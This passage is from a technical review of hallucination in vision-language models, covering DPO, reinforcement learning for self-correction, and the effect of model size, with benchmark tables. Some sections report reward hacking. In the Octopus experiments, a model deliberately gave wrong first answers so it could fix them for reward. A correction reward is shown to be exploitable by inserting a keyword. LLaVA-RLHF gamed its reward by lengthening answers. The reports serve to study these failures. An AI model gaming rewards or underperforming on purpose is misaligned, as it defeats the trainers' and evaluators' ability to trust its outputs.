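Before training, both fractions are 1, so the difference is 0, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the difference becomes 0.14, σ gives 0.53 and the loss falls to 0.63. Because the loss depends only on this difference, it can also fall when both answers become less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected answer falls by a larger factor.

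### The gain at 7B and at 13B

After training, the models answered each question once, with no correction. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The fine-tuning column is a control in which the model trained on the preferred answers but not the rejected ones.

| Starting model | Pairs | Before training | Fine-tuning on preferred answers | DPO on pairs |
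|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 4,797 | 50.82 | 51.77 | 52.45 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 738 | 54.52 | 55.13 | 55.71 |
| InternLM-XComposer-2-7B | 2,361 | 64.74 | 65.91 | 66.11 |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 8B | 1,853 | 63.14 | 64.40 | 65.02 |

Each row keeps the starting model fixed, so the backbone can't explain the gains. DPO added about 1.6 points to LLaVA-1.5 7B and 1.2 points to the 13B version. Moving from 7B to 13B without DPO added 3.7 points, more than twice the gain from DPO at either size. The 7B model with DPO was 2 points behind the 13B model without it.

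At every model size, fine-tuning on right answers, the control, produced at least half of the gain. For the 7B model, it added 0.95 of the 1.63 points, so learning from the contrast between a right and a wrong version accounts for at most the remaining 0.7.

The 13B model had less than a sixth as many pairs, so its smaller gain doesn't show that larger models benefit less. He and colleagues attribute the shortage to more advanced models producing fewer useful pairs. That can't fully explain it, because InternLM and MiniCPM were more accurate than LLaVA-1.5 13B and still produced two to three times as many. The 13B model may have changed its answers less often, as the largest LLaVA-v1.6 model seems to have done in VISCO.

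A related experiment avoids the problem of unequal data, although it doesn't use corrections. In *Towards Self-Refinement of Vision-Language Models with Triangular Consistency*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-1.5 write questions and answers about unlabelled images. They kept the pairs in which the model could reconstruct the question from the answer and the answer from the question, then trained both the 7B and 13B models on 200,000 of them. Over the seven benchmarks scored out of 100, the training added an average of 1.8 points at 7B and 1.4 at 13B, while using the 13B model without this training added 4.1. These tests also measured general ability, and the proportions are close to those that He and colleagues found.

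Differences of one or two points are not much larger than the noise. LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 68.4% on the MMBench benchmark before any correction in the prompting test, but the same untrained model scored 70.2% in the training test. However, the gains weren't limited to familiar kinds of question. The 7B model gained an average of 1.8 points on the three benchmarks that weren't sources of training questions, compared with 1.5 on the other five.

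None of this measures hallucination, because a model can choose the right option and justify it with something that isn't in the image. He and colleagues found revisions that reached the right option by luck or bad reasoning, including one that counted the chairs correctly but got their colours wrong. Only the final option decides which answer in a pair is preferred, so the method does nothing to prevent invented details, and training could even make them more likely.

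### Training on answers corrected by a stronger model

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured hallucination and used the same amount of data at both model sizes. LLaVA-1.5 answered 4,800 prompts about images. GPT-4V then scored each sentence for hallucination and rewrote the wrong ones with as few changes as possible. So the method relies on correction by a teacher model, not self-critique, and GPT-4V's feedback sometimes contained hallucinations too.

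The training had two stages. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected answers and on reference answers from an existing dataset. The second was preference training, which trained the model to favor the corrected and reference answers over its original ones. This stage used a DPO loss with extra terms, one of which trains the model to assign a lower probability to a correct answer when part of the image is masked.

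| Model | Version | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER coverage | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Before training | 34.7% | 51.6% | 0.61 |
| | After fine-tuning | 23.2% | 52.8% | 0.52 |
| | After preference training | 11.6% | 47.9% | 0.45 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | Before training | 31.8% | 51.9% | 0.52 |
| | After fine-tuning | 21.4% | 54.1% | 0.45 |
| | After preference training | 12.8% | 48.3% | 0.39 |

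On AMBER, moving from the 7B to the 13B model without training lowered the hallucination rate by about 3 points, while training lowered it by 23 points at 7B and 19 at 13B. For general accuracy, by contrast, size mattered more than training. After training, the 13B model was no better than the 7B model on AMBER, although it kept a lead of about six answers out of 96 on MMHal-Bench.

Fine-tuning on corrections cut the hallucination rate on AMBER by a third at both model sizes, while coverage rose. Preference training then roughly halved the remaining rate, but coverage fell by 5 to 6 points, so part of that reduction came from less complete descriptions. The models also became less likely to answer that an object was present, and their accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions fell from about 85% to 83%.

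Yang and colleagues fine-tuned before DPO because they expected DPO to have trouble with text written by another model. A starting model may give GPT-4V's rewrite a probability close to zero. Suppose training raises it from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻¹² and leaves the rejected answer's probability unchanged. The model will still practically never write the rewrite, but the first fraction in the loss is now 10¹⁸. With β = 0.1, that is enough to cut the pair's weight in further training from 0.5 to 0.016, so the model learns almost nothing more from it.

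Their measurements fit this explanation. Without the fine-tuning stage, preference training barely changed the probability of 200 heavily revised answers. It still lowered the 7B model's AMBER rate to 22.6%, presumably by making the rejected answers less likely, but this was about twice the rate with both stages. For the 13B model, the rate without fine-tuning was 27.5%.

### Checking the pairs before training

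A rewritten answer can keep the original hallucination, add a new one or lose correct details. In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) tested whether checking for these errors helps. They started from 8,386 pairs of answers released by an earlier project, HSA-DPO. In each pair, the preferred answer is less hallucinated than the rejected one. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini judged each pair against the image, and the pair was kept if either model approved it. For pairs that both models rejected, LLaVA-1.5 7B tried to repair the preferred answer, and GPT-4.1-mini checked the repairs.

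The judges approved 7,818 pairs, and successful repairs added 244. In a second version, the judges also received two worked examples. They approved fewer pairs, 7,132, but more repairs passed, adding 746.

For the checked pairs, Alqahtani and colleagues also changed the DPO loss so that worse hallucinations require a larger gap between the answers:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\,(\Delta - \lambda \bar{S})\right)\right]$$

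Here Δ is the difference between the two log ratios in ordinary DPO, S̄ is the severity of the hallucinations in the rejected answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is 0.5. With β at 0.1, even the most severe error shifts the value inside σ by only 0.05. At the start of training, the pair then has about 2.5% more influence than in ordinary DPO, so the change is unlikely to have had a large effect.

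All versions in the table started from LLaVA-1.5 7B, and the figures are percentages. The Object HalBench test counts invented objects in descriptions.

| Version | Object HalBench, answers with an invented object | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER coverage | POPE adversarial F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.0 | 35.9 | 51.7 | 84.2 |
| Ordinary DPO, unchecked pairs | 37.7 | 25.2 | 49.9 | 83.9 |
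| HSA-DPO's own loss, unchecked pairs | 38.0 | 25.1 | 50.0 | 83.9 |
| Checked pairs, severity loss | 36.0 | 25.5 | 49.6 | 83.9 |
| Checked pairs with worked examples, severity loss | 40.3 | 26.9 | 50.4 | not available |

Ordinary DPO on the unchecked pairs achieved nearly all of the improvement. The best checked version beat it by 1.7 points on Object HalBench, which is five answers if the test had its usual 300, and did slightly worse on AMBER. The version with the most repairs did worst of the four. Alqahtani and colleagues point out that the checked versions changed the pairs, the loss and the amount of data together, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of checking. They also ran each version only once.

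The comparison with the untrained model is much clearer. With the same starting model, training on pairs lowered the hallucination rate on AMBER by about 10 points, but coverage also fell by about 2 points. POPE scores didn't improve. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they left out the fine-tuning stage, though they used different data and a different teacher.

### Rewarding each change to a caption

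DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes new answers during training and gets a reward for each. *SC-Captioner* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to correct image captions. GPT-4o first described 6,500 images, and people then removed the errors and added missing objects. After fine-tuning on these reference captions, the model wrote a caption, was asked to correct it, and wrote a second version.

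A program extracts the objects, attributes and relations from both versions and from the reference. The main part of the reward for objects is

$$\sum_{\text{added objects}} (s - \tau_a) + \sum_{\text{removed objects}} (\tau_r - s)$$

where s, which is at most 1, is the similarity between an object and the closest one in the reference, and the two τ values are thresholds. Take the plate of broccoli with the imaginary fork, and set both thresholds to 0.6. Suppose the second caption removes the fork, whose similarity to anything in the reference is 0.3, and adds a carrot that the reference mentions. The reward is 0.3 for the fork plus 0.4 for the carrot. Removing the broccoli instead would cost 0.4. The full reward includes similar terms for attributes and relations, and a further penalty for wrong additions and removals.

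A positive reward makes the second caption more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Another term in the loss keeps the first caption close to what the model would have written before this stage, so the model doesn't lose its ability to describe images.

The table shows results on 500 images before and after the correction step. Precision is the percentage of mentioned objects that are in the image, so higher precision means less hallucination. Recall is the percentage of reference objects that the caption mentions.

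| Starting model | Training | Precision, first → corrected | Recall, first → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | None | 81.1 → 81.4 | 48.4 → 48.3 |
| | Fine-tuning | 78.2 → 78.2 | 62.2 → 62.4 |
| | Fine-tuning and DPO | 76.6 → 75.3 | 62.9 → 64.8 |
| | Fine-tuning and correction reward | 77.9 → 77.6 | 64.1 → 66.1 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | None | 83.7 → 83.6 | 56.8 → 56.1 |
| | Fine-tuning | 80.0 → 80.5 | 62.7 → 62.2 |
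| | Fine-tuning and DPO | 79.9 → 78.8 | 64.9 → 65.4 |
| | Fine-tuning and correction reward | 80.5 → 80.2 | 64.5 → 66.0 |

The correction reward didn't reduce hallucination, measured as the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image. For LLaVA-1.5, this share rose from about 19% before any training to 22% after the full procedure. The captions became much more complete, and the correction step mostly added objects that the first caption had missed, at nearly the same error rate. DPO always used the reference caption as the preferred answer and the model's own correction as the rejected answer. It did worse because it taught the models to make many more changes without making those changes more accurate.

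Removing the penalty for mistakes lowered the precision of Qwen2-VL's corrected captions from 80.2% to 77.5% and slightly raised recall.

More than half of the gain from reinforcement learning was already present in the first caption. Qwen2-VL's F1 on objects was 69.5 after fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, it was 70.7 for the first caption and 71.6 for the corrected one. Rewarding only the first caption, with no correction step in training, gave 70.6, so learning to correct added about one point.

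### When useful corrections are too rare to learn from

Reinforcement learning can reward a successful correction only if the model produces one. Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, found that this is rare. When they added "Wait" after the answers of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length, it changed 0.3% of its answers from wrong to right and 0.2% from right to wrong. When they trained with a prompt that encouraged corrections, the share of successful ones stayed below 1%.

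Octopus creates examples of successful correction by recombining attempts the model has already produced. For each question, the model writes eight outputs, each with a first attempt, a marker and a second attempt. Octopus can join any first attempt to any second attempt, which gives 64 combinations. If six of the first attempts are wrong and two of the second attempts are right, 12 combinations go from wrong to right, even if no single output did. Octopus then selects 16 examples, balancing good and bad outcomes and favouring those that go from wrong to right.

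This works only if every second attempt is a complete answer that makes sense after any first attempt. To teach that format, Ding and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on 10,000 examples. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, wrote the second attempts in these examples with access to the correct answers.

Another problem was that the model could earn more reward by getting its first attempt wrong on purpose. The reward was 1 point for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.75 for two right answers, 0 for two wrong ones and −0.25 for turning a right answer into a wrong one. After about 200 training steps, the model was giving wrong first answers after correct reasoning and then fixing them.

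Ding and colleagues solved this by training in two stages. In the first, the reward affects only the second attempt, and a separate term keeps the first attempt close to the starting model's behaviour. In the second, the reward also affects the first attempt, but only when both attempts are right or both are wrong, so a correct second attempt never reinforces a wrong first one.

The resulting model, Octopus-8B, averaged 71.7% over seven benchmarks, compared with 62.2% for the starting model. Most of that gain doesn't depend on learning to correct. GSPO, a reinforcement learning method without a correction step, reached 70.7% from the same starting model, although it took longer to train. Octopus also had the 10,000 examples from the larger model, which may account for some of its one-point lead. Its average fell to 67.4% without the recombination and to 68.6% when the attempts were joined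 at random.

These are mainly tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The exception, and the test closest to hallucination, is HallusionBench, which tests whether visual illusions or expectations from language mislead a model. Accuracy there rose from 58.8% to 64.2%, but the initial fine-tuning alone reached 62.0%, and GSPO reached 62.5%. DAPO, another reinforcement learning method, had the best result without a correction step, at 63.7%, half a point lower than with self-correction.

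### Correcting the output of image tools

*Think, Look, and Revise* trains a model to check the output of tools, including an object detector, a zoom function and a depth estimator. If the detector returns the wrong photo on a wall, for example, the model should detect the error and either query the detector again with a more precise description or rely on the image directly. Gemini-2.5-Pro generated the first training examples, which included both successful and failed tool calls. The model was then trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for the final answer, the format, corrections and the position of objects.

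Two of these rewards are easy to exploit. The correction reward is +1 if the answer is right and the reasoning contains the word "re-examine", −1 if the word appears and the answer is wrong, and 0 if the word is missing. It doesn't check whether the model changed anything, so a model that is right 70% of the time would average 0.4 just by adding the word to every answer. The position reward includes a bonus for improving on the first estimate of where an object is, so a worse first estimate allows a larger bonus. The same kind of incentive led the model to learn the wrong behavior in the Octopus experiments.

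Training Qwen2.5-VL with this method raised its accuracy on nine general benchmarks at both model sizes, but none of the reported scores is a hallucination rate.

| Version | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.0% | 69.2% |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without tools or the new rewards | 62.0% | 71.8% |
| Full method | 67.9% | 73.2% |

Training added 5.9 points at 3B and 4.0 at 7B, so the trained 3B model came close to the untrained 7B one. Compared with the control in the second row, the full method still added 5.9 points at 3B but only 1.3 at 7B. The paper suggests that tools and the new rewards make up for the smaller model's weaker reasoning.

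The 7B model also got worse on five of the nine benchmarks, falling 5 points on BLINK, a test of visual perception. Its largest gains were on counting and spatial questions, which resemble the training data. At 3B, removing the correction reward lowered the average from 67.9% to 64.5%, which suggests that the reward contributed to the gain despite its flaws. Without the same test at 7B, it isn't clear how much of the larger model's improvement came from learning to correct and how much from having the tools.

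## How much a larger language model reduces hallucination by itself

In Yang and colleagues' tests, moving from LLaVA-1.5 7B to 13B without extra training lowered the hallucination rate on AMBER by about 3 points. Most other comparisons of model sizes also show a small improvement, even with ten times as many parameters, and a few show none. Changing the image encoder, training data or backbone family has often made a bigger difference.

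### LLaVA and InstructBLIP at several sizes

In an early controlled test in 2023, Zhai and colleagues compared LLaVA models with 7B, 13B and 33B backbones, all trained on the same data, and InstructBLIP models with 7B and 13B backbones. Each model answered POPE's questions and wrote detailed captions for 100 images. GPT-4 then extracted the objects from the captions and checked them against the annotated objects. All figures in the table are percentages.

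| Model | Accuracy on POPE (popular) | Captions with an invented object | Mentioned objects that were invented | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 65.1 | 82 | 25.3 | 33.6 |
| LLaVA 13B | 70.8 | 79 | 23.8 | 33.6 |
| LLaVA 33B | 72.4 | 82 | 21.8 | 31.3 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 71.3 | 72 | 22.3 | 29.8 |
| InstructBLIP 13B | 80.5 | 64 | 16.7 | 33.6 |

The larger LLaVA models did better on POPE because they answered "yes" less often. Half of the questions are about absent objects, so accuracy is the average of recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes") and the share of absent objects that get a "no". By this calculation, LLaVA correctly answered "no" for 37% of the absent objects at 7B and 54% at 33B, while its recall fell by only 3 points.

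The share of LLaVA's captions with an invented object was the same at 33B as at 7B, but the average number of invented objects per caption fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. The share can stay the same despite such an improvement, because a caption that goes from three invented objects to one still counts toward it. The 33B model also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects in the image.

InstructBLIP improved on every measure, including coverage. Its difference from LLaVA may come from training, which changes the backbone in LLaVA but only the connector in InstructBLIP. LLaVA's backbone can therefore learn from its training captions to name objects that the encoder can't detect, and a larger backbone could learn this just as well. Zhai and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

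They found that more training data could make hallucination worse. When they increased LLaVA 7B's instruction data from 80,000 examples to 158,000, the share of invented objects rose from 19.7% to 25.3%, although the captions also became longer. The 7B model with less data had a lower rate than the 33B model with more. The size comparison on POPE's adversarial questions also seems to use the wrong 7B model. The 57.1% it lists for LLaVA 7B matches the model trained on 80,000 examples. The one trained on 158,000 scored 58.5%, so the gain from 7B to 33B was 7.8 points rather than 9.2.

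Higher image resolution helped more consistently. In the resolution test mentioned earlier, which used a 13B backbone, the share of invented objects fell from 21.7% at 112 pixels to 19.3% at 224 and 16.0% at 336, and coverage rose slightly. Going from 224 to 336 pixels reduced the share about as much as going from a 7B to a 33B backbone. Zhai and colleagues concluded that a larger backbone reduces hallucination, but not by much.

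### The same models on different tests

InstructBLIP's improvement disappears on HQH, a benchmark of 4,000 open questions about images that Yan and colleagues built after auditing existing tests. HQH counts a response as hallucinated if its main answer is wrong or if it adds a false claim. InstructBLIP's rate was 61.0% at 7B and 66.2% at 13B. On questions about which objects are present and how many there are, the share of wrong answers rose from 50% to 61%. Yan and colleagues describe the two sizes' results as nearly identical, but a 5-point gap on 4,000 questions is too large to attribute to chance.

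The wording of the question and the way the model picks its words can also reverse the effect of size. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, tested LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B on POPE, using the test settings of two earlier methods, M3ID and VDD. They also tested their own method, which reduces the influence of what the language model expects without seeing the image. For each possible next word, the model computes one score with the image, l_m, and one from the text alone, l_u. The adjusted score is

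$$l_m + \alpha\,(l_m - l_u)$$

Suppose α = 1, "fork" scores 2.0 with the image and 3.0 without it, and "carrot" scores 1.8 with the image and 0.5 without it. Ordinarily the model would favour "fork". After the adjustment, "fork" scores 1.0 and "carrot" scores 3.1.

| Test setting | Method | Accuracy at 7B | Accuracy at 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3ID | Ordinary sampling | 64.9% | 63.8% |
| M3ID | Adjusted scores | 85.6% | 86.3% |
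| VDD | Ordinary sampling | 81.4% | 81.9% |
| VDD | Adjusted scores | 84.9% | 85.8% |

With ordinary sampling, the 13B model was 1.1 points less accurate than the smaller model in one setting and 0.5 points more accurate in the other. Switching settings changed each model's accuracy by more than 16 points. A study that used only one setting could find the larger model slightly better or slightly worse, but either result would be weak evidence of an effect of size.

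Ren and colleagues argue that hallucinations come mainly from the language model's priors and not from the image encoder. If so, a larger language model wouldn't necessarily help, since it has priors too. In one of their examples, LLaVA-1.5 13B is given a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs and answers "seven", the same answer it gives without the picture.

Their evidence that the encoder doesn't cause the hallucinations is weaker than it looks. They took the POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 had got wrong and tested whether its encoder alone could detect whether the object was present. It was right 83% of the time, with a precision of 83.7% and a recall of 98.3%. These figures imply that the object was present in about 82% of the questions, so always answering "present" would have scored almost as well. They also imply that the encoder correctly rejected only about 15% of the absent objects,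 which are the ones LLaVA had hallucinated.

Ren and colleagues also found that LLaVA-1.5's predictions with and without the image were more similar when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This fits their explanation, but it would also happen if the encoder supplied too little detail and the language model had to guess.

*HALLUSIONBENCH* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports an older result that is more favourable to size. Its benchmark has 1,129 yes/no questions, many about images that people edited to contradict common knowledge. The paper reports noticeably less hallucination in larger models, and cites LLaVA-1.5 13B and BLIP2-T5, which has 12.1 billion parameters in total. But it lists each model at only one size, so the models also differ in backbone and training data. BLIP2-T5 scored 48.1%, compared with 40.5% for an 8.2-billion-parameter version of BLIP-2 with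 a different language model. LLaVA-1.5 13B scored 46.9%, slightly below the much smaller mPLUG-Owl-v2 and only a point above random guessing.

### Changing one part at a time

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, separated the effects of size, backbone family and image encoder more clearly. They looked for real photographs that make a model answer "yes" to "Can you see a ... in this image?" when the object isn't there. For each of 380 objects, the search worked roughly as follows:

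1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. For a ptarmigan, a bird of cold mountain regions, one might be a bare mountainside.
2. DASH searches a web-scale image collection for photographs that match the descriptions. In a second version, it first generates artificial images that mislead the model, then searches for similar photographs.
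3. It keeps the photographs in which an object detector finds no sign of the object but the model says "yes".
4. It looks for more photographs like these, to check that the error is systematic.

They ran the search on three models, PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT (also called LLaVA-v1.6), and then showed the photographs to other models. The table gives the share of photographs that misled each model and the share of objects each model recognised in ordinary images that did contain them.

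| What changed | Version | Misled | Present objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone size, in Qwen2-VL | 7B | 19% | 85% |
| | 72B | 18% | 85% |
| Backbone family, in LLaVA-NeXT | Vicuna | 49% | 87% |
| | Mistral | 31% | 83% |
| | Llama 3 | 26% | 81% |
| Image encoder, in Prismatic | CLIP | 60% | 83% |
| | SigLIP | 43% | 77% |

The LLaVA-NeXT rows use only photographs from the text-based search on PaliGemma, so all three versions are tested on the same images. The other rows are averages over all the searches.

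Making the backbone ten times larger helped slightly but consistently, with the 72B model scoring 2 or 3 points higher on five of the six sets of photographs and the same on the sixth. Replacing Vicuna with Llama 3 nearly halved the error rate with the same encoder and training procedure. The Llama version was also somewhat less likely to recognise objects that were present, so part of the difference comes from saying "yes" less often. The same is true of the change from CLIP to SigLIP.

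These percentages are much higher than error rates on ordinary images because the search selects photographs that fool other models. This selection also makes the test harder than POPE, where newer models already score so well that a larger backbone can't gain much. PaliGemma 2, a 3B model, correctly rejected 97% of absent objects on POPE but only 41% on a benchmark that Augustin and colleagues built from their hardest photographs.

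Some of POPE's labels are also wrong. Augustin and colleagues checked 137 POPE questions on which PaliGemma appeared to have reported an absent object. The object was visible in a quarter of them, and another 23% were ambiguous. Of the photographs they checked from their own search, 5% contained the object and 8% were ambiguous.

### Larger and newer backbones

*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful size comparison for newer open models. Its benchmark, UniHall, has 2,170 questions about objects, instructions and outside knowledge. The roughly 1,000 object questions cover existence, attributes and relations, and are the closest to hallucination about an image. The table combines these results with those from HQH. A negative change means less hallucination.

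| Model | Size | Benchmark | Hallucination rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (OPT) | 3B → 7B | HQH | 86.3% → 82.6% | −3.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna) | 7B → 13B | HQH | 83.2% → 82.7% | −0.5 |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna) | 7B → 13B | HQH | 61.0% → 66.2% | +5.2 |
| InstructBLIP (Flan-T5) | 3B → 11B | HQH | 59.4% → 59.6% | +0.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7B → 13B | HQH | 57.4% → 55.0% | −2.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 (Vicuna) | 7B → 13B | UniHall, objects | 39.4% → 40.0% | +0.6 |
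| LLaVA-v1.6 | 7B → 34B | UniHall, objects | 39.4% → 36.4% | −3.0 |
| InternVL3.5 | 8B → 14B | UniHall, objects | 35.6% → 34.1% | −1.5 |
| InternVL3.5 | 8B → 38B | UniHall, objects | 35.6% → 32.7% | −2.9 |

InternVL3.5 (2025) shows the steadiest trend. Its 30B model scored 33.0%, so the rate fell with each increase in size. But the total drop from 8B to 38B is only about 29 questions in 1,000, not far above what chance could produce. The scoring is also uncertain, since this metric agreed with human judgement on only 74% of the answers checked.

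The models within these families also differ in ways other than size. InternVL3.5 38B has an image encoder of 5.5 billion parameters, compared with 0.3 billion in the 8B and 14B models, so the larger encoder could account for some of its lower hallucination rate. The 30B model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. LLaVA-v1.6 34B has a backbone derived from Yi instead of Vicuna, so going from 7B to 34B changes the backbone's family as well as its size.

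LLaVA-v1.6 34B is another example of a larger model doing better on objects and worse elsewhere. Its overall hallucination rate on UniHall was 47.3%, compared with 45.2% at 7B. Sycophancy, which here means going along with a misleading claim in the question, rose from 27% of the test cases at 7B to 52% at 34B. Errors of detail in questions about outside knowledge rose from 44% to 71%.

Differences between model families are much larger than differences between sizes. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, from 2025, had a rate of 23.9% on the object questions, close to GPT-5's 21.7%. That is 15 points lower than LLaVA-v1.6 7B, from 2024, and about 12 points lower than LLaVA-v1.6 34B. Comparing an older 7B model with a newer 72B one could easily make an improvement that came mostly from the newer model's design and training look like an effect of size.

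Qwen3-VL 8B scored 25.9% on the object questions, 2 points worse than its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Zhou, Song and colleagues point out that the newer model does better on general tests of image understanding and reasoning, so better reasoning doesn't guarantee fewer hallucinations.

A new generation usually changes the encoder and the training data along with the backbone, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from the backbone. Fairer tests change only the backbone. LLaVA-MORE's newer backbone, for example, lowered LLaVA-1.5's share of invented objects by only 1.0 point. The three versions of LLaVA-NeXT that differed so much in DASH scored 39.4% with Vicuna, 39.3% with Mistral and 37.4% with Llama 3 on UniHall's object questions. A newer backbone of similar size can therefore make a large difference on photographs chosen to mislead a model but very little on a broader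 set of questions.

### Errors in the strongest current models

Companies generally don't publish the sizes of their strongest models, so we can't plot hallucination against size for them. Their remaining errors can still show whether much better language abilities remove mistakes about images. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from several leading companies on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, or what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is.

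The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and closely related versions of the same question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark. Because this is a share of all errors, it depends partly on how many of the questions involve images. Kelly and colleagues also chose starting questions that at least one of five recent models had failed, which favours the kinds of question those models get wrong. Many of the errors are miscounts or misreadings rather than invented objects.

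Perception is also still a weak point in other recent benchmarks. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests intuitive judgements about scenes, 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models came from misperceiving something visible, and only 5% from abstract reasoning. Most of the rest came from wrong inferences about things the image didn't show directly. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides visual perception into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of them but did worse than Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception. Before GPT-6 Astra was added, all eight models tested had failed 62% of the counting questions in all three runs.

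Letting a model reason for longer is another way to use a stronger language model, but Kelly and colleagues found that it helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. It still helped a little in Zhou, Song and colleagues' results, where turning on extended reasoning lowered MiMo-VL 7B's hallucination rate on object questions by 2.4 points in one version and 4.1 in another. InternVL3.5's rate fell by about as much when the model size increased from 8B to 38B.

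## Separating self-critique from the backbone in published comparisons

Lee and colleagues compared Volcano with LURE, Woodpecker and several LLaVA models on MMHal-Bench. Volcano did best, but most of the other systems started from weaker models. The table groups the LLaVA-based systems by starting model. Lee and colleagues also trained a second version, Volcano⁻, from LLaVA-SFT+ instead of LLaVA-1.5.

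| System | Starting model | Backbone size | Average score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LURE | MiniGPT-4 (for the reviser) | 13B | 1.90 | 0.58 |
| Woodpecker | None, combines three existing models | Mixed | 1.98 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-SFT+ 7B | Starting model itself | 7B | 1.76 | 0.67 |
| LLaVA-RLHF 7B | LLaVA-SFT+ 7B | 7B | 2.05 | 0.68 |
| Volcano⁻ 7B | LLaVA-SFT+ 7B | 7B | 2.19 | 0.59 |
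| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Starting model itself | 7B | 2.42 | 0.55 |
| Volcano 7B | LLaVA-1.5 7B | 7B | 2.60 | 0.49 |
| LLaVA-SFT+ 13B | Starting model itself | 13B | 2.43 | 0.55 |
| LLaVA-RLHF 13B | LLaVA-SFT+ 13B | 13B | 2.53 | 0.57 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | Starting model itself | 13B | 2.54 | 0.52 |
| Volcano 13B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | 13B | 2.64 | 0.48 |

LLaVA-1.5 7B scores higher than LURE and Woodpecker without correcting its answers. It leads LURE by 0.52 points, and Volcano 7B leads LURE by 0.70, so about three quarters of Volcano's lead existed before any self-critique training. The same is true of 0.44 points of Volcano's 0.62-point lead over Woodpecker. LURE's reviser has a 13B backbone, so its lower score isn't due to a smaller language model.

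Lee and colleagues also conclude from the comparison with Woodpecker that the corrector needs to receive the image directly. That may be true, but a better starting model would produce the same scores.

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Description Grounding Reduces Hallucinations and Boosts Reasoning in LVLMs*, removed this problem for LURE and Woodpecker by running both on LLaVA-1.5. Both methods improved the model's descriptions on AMBER but did little for questions that need reasoning. They didn't test Volcano. They also compared six models with 7B backbones, and the newer ones did better on AMBER, so models of the same nominal size can perform very differently before any correction method is applied.

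Correction methods can score much closer together when they use the same backbone. *Kestrel* (2026) reports results on InternVL3.5 for both Woodpecker and DeGF, which generates an image from the answer and uses it as feedback. Their scores on nine POPE tests differed by less than 0.4 points.

### LLaVA-RLHF and the matched version of Volcano

LLaVA-RLHF allows a fairer comparison, because Volcano⁻ has the same starting model. Sun and colleagues built LLaVA-RLHF in three steps:

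1. LLaVA-SFT+ wrote pairs of answers to 10,000 prompts. For each pair, people chose the answer with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if neither had any. This cost about $3,000.
2. A 13B reward model learned to give the chosen answer a higher score than the other one. It also received captions of the image or, for some questions, written explanations of the correct answer, so that it could recognise false claims.
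3. Reinforcement learning trained LLaVA-SFT+ to write answers with high rewards, with penalties for length and for moving too far from its original behaviour.

If r_c is the reward for the chosen answer and r_r the reward for the rejected one, the loss in the second step is

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)\right]$$

Reinforcement learning with the captions and penalties brought the 7B model to 2.1 on MMHal-Bench. Without them, the model stayed at 1.8, the same score as LLaVA-SFT+, because it learned to earn rewards by writing longer answers.

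LLaVA-RLHF makes no corrections when it answers. Volcano 7B, which starts from LLaVA-1.5, leads LLaVA-RLHF 7B by 0.55 points, but Volcano⁻, which starts from LLaVA-SFT+, leads it by only 0.14. The other 0.41 points, about three quarters of the lead, come from the change of starting model. The two starting models differ in training data and image resolution, but they have the same 7B backbone, so size can't account for the gap.

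Self-critique and the backbone contribute more evenly to Volcano's lead in hallucination rate. Volcano 7B's rate is 19 points below LLaVA-RLHF 7B's. Volcano⁻, which starts from the same model as LLaVA-RLHF 7B, keeps roughly half of that lead, with a rate 9 points below.

The same figures also allow a comparison of each version of Volcano with its own starting model.

| Starting model | Hallucination rate, before → after Volcano training | Average score, before → after |
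|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-SFT+ 7B | 0.67 → 0.59 | 1.76 → 2.19 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.55 → 0.49 | 2.42 → 2.60 |

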